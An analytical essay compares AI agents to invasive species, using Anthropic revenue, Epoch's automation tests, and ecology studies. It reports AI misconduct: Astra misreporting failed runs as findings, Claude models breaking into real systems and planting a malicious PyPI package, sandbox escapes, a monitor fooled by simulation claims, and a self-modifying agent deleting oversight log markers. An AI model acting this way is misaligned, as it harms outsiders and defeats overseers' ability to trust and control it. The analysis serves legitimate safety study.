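Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI* reports that by April OpenAI was earning $2 billion a month and Anthropic had more than a thousand business customers each spending over $1 million a year. These customers had much cheaper alternatives. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, for example, while GLM-5.2 costs about a ninth as much.

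Anthropic does not seem to have achieved this growth by selling below cost. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which suggests that customers were paying more than it cost to serve them. The company still made a net loss for the quarter, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

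However, revenue is a misleading guide to how many agents are running. A company that charges nine times as much per token can earn the same revenue from a ninth of the use. Buyers also don't pay for the best model for every task. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking into cheaper models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Fable 5.2 already isn't worth its price for many tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes the model isn't appreciably better than Anthropic's own Opus 5.5. The cost formula predicts that buyers will save the expensive model for work in which failure is costly or cheaper models often fail.

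Epoch AI's tests on its own work help explain why buyers still pay high prices for quality. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye gave six models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues consider that a failed task, because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, Astra set a limit on output so low that 22% of runs could not return any answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A reader who trusted that report would have drawn a false conclusion, and the price of the tokens doesn't reflect the harm from such errors.

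In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Buyers who choose by benchmark scores could therefore miss a large difference in how much fixing the work will need. Models have met the standard only on the simplest work so far. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt, and now partly automates that task.

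### Quality is not alignment

None of this shows that buyers pay for alignment. Astra's misread experiment was a failure of competence, and a very competent agent can still break rules to finish a job. Competence and alignment overlap in practice, since following instructions is part of doing a job well, but evidence from Anthropic shows that an agent can have one without the other.

Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. One version's training included tasks intended to teach the model when to stop. For example, a task might be impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward only if it accepted failure. The second version's training left out these tasks and penalised unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees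 found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it because it believed customers would prefer it too.

Anthropic now calls leaving those tasks out a mistake. It thinks their absence probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusual misalignment, and it no longer believes the tasks made the model lazy, as it once suspected. Keeping them may therefore not have required giving up any usability. But the episode is still evidence against the idea that buyers will select for alignment. Staff at a safety-focused company tried both versions and preferred the less aligned one, because in ordinary use they could see how helpful each model was but learned little about what it would do in a rare, difficult situation.

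Anthropic's revenue supports the same conclusion. It grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, even though the company disclosed break-ins by its models in July and September. Growth in the previous quarter was about 144%. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown mainly to customers' dislike of several recent Opus models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If that is right, customers cared more about how well the models worked than about the break-ins. But the break-ins happened during tests and harmed outsiders, so customers had less reason to care about them. A model that robbed its own users would be a better test of whether misalignment drives customers away.

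### Four break-ins by Claude models

The break-ins also raise doubts about whether any current agent is carefully aligned. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January. OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of a test environment.

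All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner. In each one, Claude was told to retrieve a secret from a target machine and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic builds into its released products.

Mythos 5 caused the most serious incident. It used a disposable email address to register an account with PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The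 model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outsider's system and stopped when it realised that the system was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

In July Anthropic described these events as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence. Fresh copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the history were also much more likely to judge the system real. Anthropic concluded that its models had shown "biased reasoning",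 reading evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

Anthropic then built simulations to see how often its models would do such things. One was a security exercise with no permitted solution. Others were ordinary software jobs that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment that confines it.

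| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and models that concluded the setting was fake were right. Even so, the rates suggest that not everything a careful developer sells is "carefully aligned". Mythos 5 did severe harm almost seven times as often as Sonnet 5, from the same company. Sonnet 4.6 was among the better models in the security exercise but the worst at staying in its sandbox. The label makes more sense when applied to a particular version of a model doing a particular kind of work. During the incidents, Mythos 5 was a poorly aligned model under loose oversight,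 even though its developer was trying to be careful.

Defenders of careful developers can reply that every model has faults, and that oversight lets developers find, disclose and correct them. Anthropic kept records of what its models had done. It searched about 141,000 of these records before the July disclosure and roughly 481 million after finding the fourth incident, and it notified the affected organisations. It also gave METR, an independent evaluation group, access to its records and staff for an investigation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new monitors that can halt a test when a model reaches the internet unexpectedly. Mythos 5.1 also behaves much better than Mythos 5 in the simulations. By contrast, someone running a variant with its safeguards removed on a rented server may keep no records, and nobody would then learn of a similar break-in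 unless the victim noticed it.

The reply is a good one, but the correction came late. Anthropic found the January incident only in August, and its first public account of the other three described its own models too favorably. One of its monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. That monitor reads a model's written reasoning along with its actions, and it flagged only about 1% of the actions because it treated Mythos 5's claims to be in a simulation as true. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence for close oversight than for trusting a developer's reputation.

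### Buyers who do not pay for the damage

In the cost formula, the buyer bears all of the damage. If the buyer bears only a tenth, the threshold at which the expensive agent becomes the better choice rises from $614 to about $6,140. If the buyer bears none, the cheap agent is the better choice however dangerous it is.

A small company can be close to that position without intending any harm. Suppose a start-up with $50,000 in the bank runs an agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $10 million of damage to other people. The expected damage is $10,000, but the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $50. Compulsory insurance would restore most of the incentive to prevent the damage, because the insurer would charge for the part the start-up could not pay.

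Criminals often make their money by harming others, though they still want agents that work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks, in which people tried to use Claude and which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But careful developers refuse to serve criminals, which leaves open a niche for variants stripped of their safeguards, whatever its share of the market.

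Careful developers also turn away some people who intend no harm. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the coding agents Claude Code and Codex began refusing to help owners reverse-engineer their own devices. An owner who wants to repair an old one can instead run an open-weight model at home, where Anthropic and OpenAI have no logs or monitors.

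## The view that people and institutions decide which agents spread

The owner repairing an old device switched to an open-weight model because two companies had changed what their agents would refuse. The open model had not changed. Some people think AI agents will spread mostly in this way. In their view, companies, regulators and users decide which agents get work, and an agent's own traits matter mainly because they influence those decisions.

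### Spread at the speed of organisations

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. (They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor.) They distinguish invention, which produces new methods such as large language models, from innovation, which turns methods into products, and adoption, the decision to use those products. Different factors limit the speed of each. In an interview with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said that adoption depends on how fast people change their behaviour and organisations work out new business models, which has little to do with how fast the technology improves. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest economic and social effects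 to take decades.

They also object to comparisons like the one with invasive species. In their essay, they criticise both utopians and doomsayers for treating AI as "akin to a separate species", and reject the idea that AI itself determines its future. In Hui and colleagues' growth equation, r is how well a newcomer does in its environment. On their essay's view, people largely set r and can change it.

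Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast of decades as a worldview and attach no probabilities to it. Some adoption has already been much faster. Anthropic's quarterly revenue, for example, grew about twelvefold in a year. They could answer that buying access to a model is much easier than reorganising a hospital around it, which is a good answer about the effects on the economy. But loosely overseen agents can spread without that kind of reorganisation. If a hospital takes eighteen months to approve a scheduling agent and a hobbyist installs one in an afternoon, the slow approval process delays the careful hospital and hardly affects the careless hobbyist. The process does keep the hobbyist's agent away from the hospital's patient records, where it could do far more damage than on a laptop.

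### Defences that work against any agent

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) sort opinions by whether people think AI could transform society and whether they think bottlenecks outside the technology will limit its effects. Many AI executives think AI could transform society and that these bottlenecks won't limit its effects. Some of the industry's harshest critics agree, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people take the bottlenecks seriously but treat existing institutions as fixed, and try to limit adoption.

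Kapoor and colleagues answer yes to both. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will still take years. The researchers want to know whether regulators could make the trials faster without making them less safe. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they don't want to rely on aligning every model or keeping dangerous ones out of people's hands. They treat alignment as one of several defences, and see resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, as the most neglected.

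For example, a bank that phones its customer before making a large transfer can stop a fraud without knowing whether the request came from a person, a well-aligned agent or an agent stripped of its safeguards.

The number of dangerous agents matters less when society is resilient, but it still matters. In the earlier example, 2 million loosely overseen agents had about an 86% chance of causing at least one catastrophe in a year. If society's defences stop nine in ten catastrophes, the chance falls to about 18%. If the number of agents then grows to 20 million, the chance rises back to about 86%, and the defences would have to stop 99 in 100 catastrophes to bring it down to about 18% again.

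In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." The two aims can conflict. If a government promotes diffusion by making all agents easier to deploy, it helps a hospital that has been too slow to adopt a well-supervised agent, but it also helps people who don't supervise their agents at all.

### How AI agents differ from organisms

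Even someone who finds the ecological comparison useful has to allow for four differences.

People decide whether most copies of an AI agent get made. A weights file does nothing until someone runs it, whereas knotweed spreads underground whatever the landowner wants. Under a test that biologists use, an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and Boudry and Friederich apply this test to AI. Even house cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most of them choose their own mates. AI systems pass the test more clearly than cats do, since GPT-5 was not a slightly altered copy that GPT-4 left behind after competing in the wild. Agents that recruited other agents without any human decision would fail it.

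People also design most of the changes to AI systems. Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, which treats natural selection as a matter of degree. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents and differ from them in many small, random ways. AI developers design large changes with some idea of what each will do, and they take ideas from rivals' models as well as their own earlier ones. Boudry and Friederich argue that the more developers do this, the less natural selection explains.

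Agents can inherit what earlier agents learned, whereas a dog that learns to open a gate does not pass the skill on to its puppies. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian and contrast it with Darwinian inheritance, which excludes such traits. *Instrumental succession* (2026) compares the pre-training of language models to Lamarckian inheritance, since expressions that people pick up and use often become part of the model. A developer can likewise save an agent's successful workaround in its weights or instructions, and every later copy will have it.

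Finally, a company can update millions of copies of a hosted model in one evening, but someone who downloaded a model's weights last year still has last year's model. A safety fix therefore reaches hosted agents quickly and may never reach downloaded ones. Similarly, a bad update could harm every customer of a hosted model without affecting downloaded copies. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* warns that if one AI learned to escape human control, every other AI could learn the trick immediately, and calls this impossible in nature. Both claims are too strong. Agents can share a trick immediately only if something connects them, and bacteria pass genes to their neighbours as well as to their offspring, though not to a whole population overnight.

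### Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed evolution

How much faster do populations adapt when changes are designed or learned? Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work this out for a simple population. Each individual takes action a with probability f, and otherwise takes action b. In each generation the environment rewards a with probability p, and otherwise rewards b. Individuals that took the rewarded action have m offspring and the rest have none. The expected growth rate, in logarithms, is

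I(f) = log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

This is highest when f equals p, so a lineage does best to divide its members between the two actions in proportion to the odds. Lo and Zhao call the growth that a lineage loses by behaving differently its "growth regret":

R(f) = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao then change the environment by raising p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has the behaviour that is now best, and the rest still behave in the old way. They measure how many generations pass before the population's growth regret falls to 1% of its value just after the change.

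| Mechanism | What changes | Average generations needed |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | Nobody's behaviour. The adapted lineage outgrows the rest | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Each generation learns a tenth of what it still lacks and passes that on | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Before learning, an agent also tries a modified version of itself, which closes up to half the gap | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | As above, but an evaluator picks the best of ten | 3.9 |

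Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the adapted lineage starts so rare. It grows about 8% faster per generation than the rest, so starting ten times rarer would add about 28 generations. Its starting share hardly matters under the other mechanisms. In the Lamarckian case, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so reducing regret to 1% of its initial value means reducing the gap to a tenth. At 10% per generation, that takes about 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1).

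The ranking depends on the assumptions. With these numbers, learning beats selection in the long run only if each generation closes more than 7.8% of the remaining gap. Lo and Zhao also assume that every variant is a step in the right direction, which developers can't count on.

Which lineage ends up common matters more for the contest between loosely overseen and carefully aligned agents. Under Darwinian evolution, the adapted lineage grows from one in 10,000 to nearly the whole population. Under Lamarckian evolution, the adapted behaviour also takes over, but the other lineages catch up and the first lineage's advantage fades. With the same numbers, Lo and Zhao's equations imply that its share typically ends at about 1.5 in 10,000.

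Something similar could happen with oversight. If running agents with fewer approvals is profitable, the companies that already do so may never displace their careful rivals, because those rivals can drop the approvals too. Close oversight could then disappear with almost no change in products or market shares. Good practice could spread in the same way if it were profitable. Both possibilities fit the institutional view rather well, since the change happens in operators' decisions, which regulators, insurers and customers can influence.

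Faster adaptation helps only if the agents adapt to the right target. Suppose the evaluator's target in Lo and Zhao's example is 0.55 when the best behaviour is 0.6. The agents settle on 0.55, and they get there sooner if they try more variants. Selection still favours the lineage at 0.6, but by only about 0.5% per generation, so that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

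Lo and Zhao cite a real case of search going wrong in the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant got a perfect score by disabling part of its own oversight: it removed the log markers that evaluators used to catch invented tool use.

This kind of search needs a way to score results, and some work is hard to score. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, agents will probably improve themselves fastest on tasks that benchmarks can measure, and good conduct in rare situations is among the hardest things to measure.

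### Human choice is also a selection pressure

The argument that loosely overseen agents will spread by selection requires only that some agents be copied more than others, and people can cause that as well as nature can. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* gives the examples of dogs, cattle, wheat and rice, which people changed by choosing which individuals to breed from. Farmers also carried those species across the world, so human choice can make an organism extremely successful.

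People don't always intend the results of their choices. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims for a particular trait, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the specimens they like and gradually change the breed without meaning to. A manager who keeps whichever agent asks the fewest questions unconsciously selects against agents that stop to check. Anthropic's staff did much the same when they preferred the less aligned version of Mythos 5 because it was more usable.

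Gardeners have chosen plenty of invasive plants too. Even the noxious weeds in Schmidt and Drake's Hawaiian records were ornamentals that people grew. Von Siebold's customers got a handsome, hardy plant when they bought Japanese knotweed, but other people have had to pay to dig it up. So human choice over which agents to run is reassuring only if the people choosing bear most of the harm, or if someone can reverse the choice later.

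Individual users may decide which agents spread without any institution being in charge, because millions of separate choices do not add up to a policy. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, whose paper on evolvable AI distinguished "breeder" from "ecosystem" scenarios, want AI reproduction to stay under centralised human control that is "absolute and complete", according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Nobody has that kind of control over open-weight models, even if people make every copy on purpose.

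The researchers disagree mostly about how urgent this is. Boudry calls the paper important in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, but he said in a published commentary that it overstates how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when the damage could be serious or irreversible. That is a reasonable case for acting early, though a regulator would still have to decide which deployments to act on.

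Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators can't apply it without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would examine the system of agents around a model as well as the model itself. This seems right, because testing only the weights would give the same result for the company's closely watched assistant and the hobbyist's unwatched one.

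### Which ecological findings could carry over

In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) propose assessing AI risk with ecological tools and derive three indicators from population and ecosystem models. They also discuss their analysis's limitations and what it could mean for governance. Such indicators are only as good as the match between births and deaths in the model and those of AI agents, whose weights can outlast every running copy. Seeds lying dormant in the soil are a partial parallel, but their germination doesn't depend on customer demand.

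Some population effects may not depend on biology. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theoretical model of agents that gain resources through successful cyberattacks. In the model, collaboration creates a critical population size above which agents are added faster than they are lost, even if no individual agent becomes more capable. Ecologists call a similar pattern a strong Allee effect, in which a population grows when it is above a critical size and shrinks when it is below it.

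Findings about biological invasions generally apply to AI agents best when they depend on the arithmetic of growth and worst when they depend on bodies, seasons or generation times.

| Ecological finding | Could it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A newcomer spreads if it can grow while still rare | Yes | This is arithmetic, and holds whether seeds or customers do the copying |
| Most introductions fail | Yes, but not the percentages | Model downloads are similarly lopsided, but the plant figures reflect particular places and many decades |
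| More introductions, and larger ones, make establishment likelier (propagule pressure) | Partly | More releases give a model more chances to find users, but one uploaded file can supply any number of copies |
| Seed mass and genome size help predict which plants invade | No | Agents have no counterpart. Researchers would have to test price, permissions and refusals directly |
| Newcomers thrive without their old enemies (enemy release) | Partly | An agent without monitoring also escapes a check, but its operator or host can restore the check in a day |
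| Established residents resist newcomers (biotic resistance) | Partly | Switching costs protect agents already in use, and their developers can also copy a newcomer's advantages |
| Spread often starts slowly (lag phase) | The pattern, but not its length | Compounding from a small base looks slow at first in any population, but designed and inherited changes can shorten the wait |
| Some populations grow only above a critical size (strong Allee effect) | Possibly, for agents that work together | Theory predicts it for collaborating agents, but a single agent with a paying user needs no companions |
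| People can sometimes remove every individual from an area (eradication) | For hosted agents, but hardly for downloaded weights | A host can shut down all its copies at once, but nobody can find every private copy of a file |

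## Which traits predict a successful invader

Ecologists have spent decades trying to predict invasions, and their results give a rough idea of how much an invader's success depends on its own traits. The rest depends on how many individuals arrive, which enemies and competitors they meet, and how people have already changed the place. The specific plant traits ecologists list don't carry over to AI agents, but how much traits matter overall is relevant to AI policy because weak alignment is a trait of the agent itself.

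### What invasive plants have in common

A 2010 meta-analysis pooled 117 studies covering 125 invasive plant species and 196 non-invasive ones. It defined invasive species as introduced species that were spreading and had either done damage or become very abundant. On average, the invasive species scored higher in all six groups of traits measured: physiology (such as the rate of photosynthesis), leaf area, the share of growth that goes into shoots, growth rate, size, and fitness (such as seed output).

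Of the studies, 111 compared invasive species with native plants, and only six compared them with other introduced species that had not become invasive. The invasive species had statistically significantly higher values than natives in every trait group except leaf area, but their values were significantly higher than those of other introduced species only for size and fitness.

This is probably partly because six studies are too few to detect modest differences. A direct test found no significant difference between the two sets of results. But the two comparisons also measure different things. Traits that help a newcomer outgrow the plants already there may not distinguish it from less successful newcomers. Gardeners and foresters often import plants because they grow fast, so many introduced species that never become invasive will also grow fast.

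The results also depended on which natives the invaders were compared with. Invaders had no significant advantage in any of the six groups over natives that are themselves invasive on other continents. Many invaders may simply be vigorous plants that people have moved to new places.

Klonner, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *A Source Area Approach Demonstrates Moderate Predictive Ability but Pronounced Variability*, started from the plants' native region instead. Of 1,402 non-woody species native to Austria, they found that 305 had become invasive somewhere in the world. They then tried to tell these apart from the other 1,097 using fourteen characteristics, including lifespan, height and habitat.

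The best single predictor was whether a species grows in the lowlands, which explained 29% of the variation. Maximum height explained about 5%, and how a species mates did not help. The best combined model explained 46%, which is respectable for ecology but too little to reliably tell invaders from other species. Part of that 46% reflects transport. Klonner and colleagues point out that lowland plants live among farms, roads and towns, so people are more likely to carry their seeds abroad.

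They had also expected invaders to resemble one another, because they thought only plants with a certain profile would succeed. To check, they compared how widely trait combinations varied among the 305 invaders with how widely they varied in 1,000 random samples of 305 Austrian species. The invaders varied more. One likely reason is that different plants suit different places. A tall competitor may do well in a meadow, while a short-lived species may do well in a field ploughed every year.

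The best evidence that traits predict invasion comes from a study of 93 introduced herbs established in the wild in the Czech Republic. In *Getting the Right Traits*, Moravcová, Pyšek and colleagues (2015) compared the 41 species that had spread over long distances with those that had not, a comparison the 2010 meta-analysis mostly lacked. They also measured seeds directly, whereas other researchers usually rely on databases. They pressed seeds against wild boar fur to see how many stuck, floated them in beakers, and dropped them to time their fall.

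A classification tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, then separated the invasive species from the others. About two thirds of the species taller than 0.8 metres were invasive. Among the shorter species, 90% of those with light seeds that clung well to fur were invasive. Of the short species whose seeds clung poorly, 71% were invasive if they produced more than about 38,000 seeds per square metre, and 10% if they produced fewer. The tree misclassified 22.6% of the species, whereas guessing would have misclassified half.

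The Czech and Austrian results can be reconciled because the studies measured success over different areas. Moravcová and colleagues asked which species spread in one country, with one climate and a limited range of habitats, while Klonner and colleagues counted success anywhere on Earth. Traits seem to predict invasions fairly well when researchers know the destination and measure the right traits, but much less well otherwise.

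### The number of founders

A small population can die out through bad luck even if the place suits it. One cold spring may kill every individual, or its few members may fail to find mates. Propagule pressure, the number of individuals introduced, should therefore affect whether a species establishes itself, whatever its traits.

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, pooled 56 studies of this effect in plants, invertebrates and vertebrates. The mean effect was 0.47 on a transformed correlation scale (95% credible interval 0.34 to 0.59), which corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.44. The effect was positive in every subset they examined, and about as strong in small field plots as in worldwide surveys. They found no sign that journals had favoured positive results.

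The link between the number of founders and invasion success was weaker in analyses that also accounted for other predictors, so the number of founders may partly reflect another trait, such as how fast a species breeds. The link was also somewhat weaker for plants than for animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a mate.

Experiments avoid most of the first problem, because the researcher decides how many founders each population gets. In eleven such studies, each tenfold increase in founders multiplied the odds of establishment by 11.1 (credible interval 7.0 to 18.5). Odds are not the same as probability. If p is the probability of success, the odds are p/(1 − p), so a population with a 10% chance has odds of 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Ten times as many founders would raise the odds to

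0.111 × 11.1 = 1.23

which is a probability of 1.23/2.23, or about 55%. At the two ends of the credible interval it would be 44% and 67%.

Having ten times as many founders helps much less when a population is already likely to survive, raising a 90% chance to 99%. In the experiments, the number of founders made the most difference between 10 and 100. Populations that started with close to 10 usually failed, while those that started with close to 100 usually survived. A port authority that cuts a beetle's arrivals from 2,000 to 400 may therefore have achieved very little. Cassey and colleagues recommend aiming for single figures or zero, and warn that even a few individuals sometimes succeed.

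All this is about whether a species establishes itself. Cassey and colleagues left out studies of how far a species spreads afterwards, so their result doesn't show that more founders lead to a more damaging invasion.

In *Propagule pressure and an invasion syndrome determine invasion success*, Vedder, Leidinger and Sarmento Cabral (2021) simulated both stages on an island. For the first 500 years, only native plants grew there. For the next 1,000 years, either one or ten foreign plants, drawn at random from 100 species, arrived at the same spot each year. Across 480 runs, only 28 species spread beyond the point of arrival, and almost four times as many did so with ten arrivals a year as with one.

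Traits mattered in the simulation too. The successful species were larger than the natives on average and scattered their seeds further. Most species that arrived but never spread were poorly suited to the island's temperature and rainfall. More arrivals gave a suitable species more chances to spread, but didn't make up for a poor match to the climate.

### Leaving enemies behind

There is good evidence for the first half of the enemy release hypothesis, that introduced species escape their old enemies. *The great escape* (Xirocostas, Ollerton and colleagues, 2023) compared leaf damage on 16 plant species at five sites in Europe, where the plants are native, and seven in Australia, where people introduced them. One trained observer made all 11,600 damage estimates by eye. The plants suffered 6.55 times as much damage in Europe. All 16 species had more damage there, though the difference was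 statistically significant for only half of them individually.

It is less clear that escaping enemies explains invasions. Only six of the 16 species are on Weeds Australia's list of invasive plants, yet the other ten also tended to have less damage in Australia, so losing enemies evidently isn't enough to make a plant invasive.

A newcomer also competes with native plants, so escaping its enemies gives it an advantage only if it suffers less damage than they do. *When the novelty wears off* (2025) reports little evidence that it does, and finds more evidence against the enemy release hypothesis as a whole than for it. Any advantage may also be temporary. Enemies from home sometimes arrive later, and local ones start eating the newcomer, so release may last as little as 50 years. Xirocostas and colleagues found no link between the size of the advantage and the time since a plant's introduction,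 but they studied only 16 species and could have missed all but a strong link.

### Resistance from residents

Sheppard, Brian and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of biotic resistance to plant invasions*, pooled 240 experiments and found that introduced plants did worse, by 0.77 standard deviations on average, where native plants, their herbivores or a more diverse native community were present. Competition had the strongest effect, followed by herbivores and diseases above ground. Enemies in the soil had no consistent effect.

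That result is solid for individual plants, but an invasion can continue even if each plant does worse. Only eight of the experiments measured population growth. An earlier review by Levine and colleagues found that residents rarely suppressed an invader completely. The experiments were also small and short. The median pot or plot covered 0.13 square metres, about two sheets of A4 paper, and the median duration was 28 weeks. Longer experiments found weaker resistance.

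In 62 of the studies, researchers also introduced native species as newcomers. Resident species held these back about as much as they did foreign ones. This kind of resistance slows newcomers whether they are dangerous or harmless.

Evidence from whole landscapes is harder to interpret. A region with many native species often has many introduced ones, because good soil and a mild climate suit both. *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions* calls this the "invasion paradox" because resistance appears mostly at small scales and reverses at larger ones. *Phylogenetic Relationships and Disturbance Explain the Resistance of Different Habitats* (2022) compared three habitats and found no support for biotic resistance. *Diverse Ecological Strategies Increase Invasion Resistance in an Experimental Grassland Restoration* (2025) concludes that the effect of species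 richness depends too heavily on circumstances for anyone to design a reliably resistant community.

Forest data suggest that resident species may matter more after an invader has arrived. In *Native diversity buffers against severity of non-native tree invasions*, Delavaux, Crowther and colleagues (2023) used records from 471,888 forest plots worldwide, 4.9% of which contained a non-native tree. Plots near shipping ports were more likely to contain one, and human factors such as port proximity were better predictors of invasion than native diversity was. Among plots that already had non-native trees, native diversity was the better predictor of how far those trees had taken over, and distance from a port no longer mattered.

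The models explained about 70% of the variation in non-native species as a share of all tree species. But that share falls automatically when a plot has more native species, even if the number of invaders stays the same. The models explained only 7–14% of the variation in non-native trees' share of trunk area, which is less affected by this problem. Diversity probably limits tree invasions, but by less than the 70% figure suggests.

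### Disturbed ground

A ploughed field or a building site gives a new species bare soil and fewer competitors. *The impact of land use on non-native species incidence and number* (Liu, Semenchuk and colleagues, 2023) examined 11,713 local communities of plants, birds, mammals, ants and spiders, and found at least one non-native species in 20.9% of them. Compared with natural vegetation that people hardly use, the odds of finding a non-native species were 3.8 times higher in natural vegetation under intense use and 27 times higher in intensively farmed cropland. If 5% of the hardly used sites had a non-native species, those odds would correspond to about 17% of the intensely used natural sites and 59% of the cropland sites. In the most heavily used urban areas, every community had at least one.

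The pattern was consistent only for plants. In each animal group, at least one kind of land that people use was not detectably more invaded than natural vegetation.

People also bring the most species to farms and cities, so a survey can't fully separate the effect of disturbance from that of propagule pressure. Experiments can separate them better, and *Exploring the complex pre-adaptations of invasive plants to anthropogenic disturbance* (2024) cites several in which even moderate disturbance helped invasive plants. On Vedder and colleagues' simulated island, however, raising random deaths from 1% to 10% a year produced only slightly more invaders. But the simulated disturbance did nothing except kill residents and newcomers alike, whereas a farmer who ploughs and fertilises a field also feeds the plants that come up first.

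### Why screening for rare invaders misfires

Suppose a country screens 10,000 plant species before allowing imports, and 100 of them (1%) would become invasive. Its test flags 85% of the invasive species and clears 85% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 85 invasive species, along with 15% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 1,485. Only about 5% of the 1,570 flagged species would have become invasive.

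Assuming 85% accuracy is generous, since the Czech tree's was 77%. The tree looked useful partly because 44% of the species in its sample were invasive. If only 1% had been invasive, a tree with the same 77% accuracy would have been right about only 3% of the species it flagged as invaders. To raise that share to half while still catching 85 of the 100 invaders, a test would have to clear more than 99% of the harmless species.

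The test is still useful. Only 15 of the 8,430 species it clears are invaders, so an importer can be fairly confident that a cleared species won't invade. Banning every species it flags would exclude about 17 harmless species for each invader kept out, which could be worthwhile for an invader as costly as Japanese knotweed.

The result depends heavily on how rare invaders are among the species tested. The 1% in the example follows from the "tens rule" if a tenth of introduced species establish themselves and a tenth of those become invasive. Among species that have already established, the same 85% test is right far more often when it predicts an invader, especially at the invasion rates that Pfadenhauer and Bradley found worldwide and on tropical islands.

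| Species screened | Share that are invasive | Share of flagged species that are invasive |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced plants, by the tens rule | 1% | 5% |
| Established plants, some continental mainlands | 7.2% | 31% |
| Established plants, by the tens rule | 10% | 39% |
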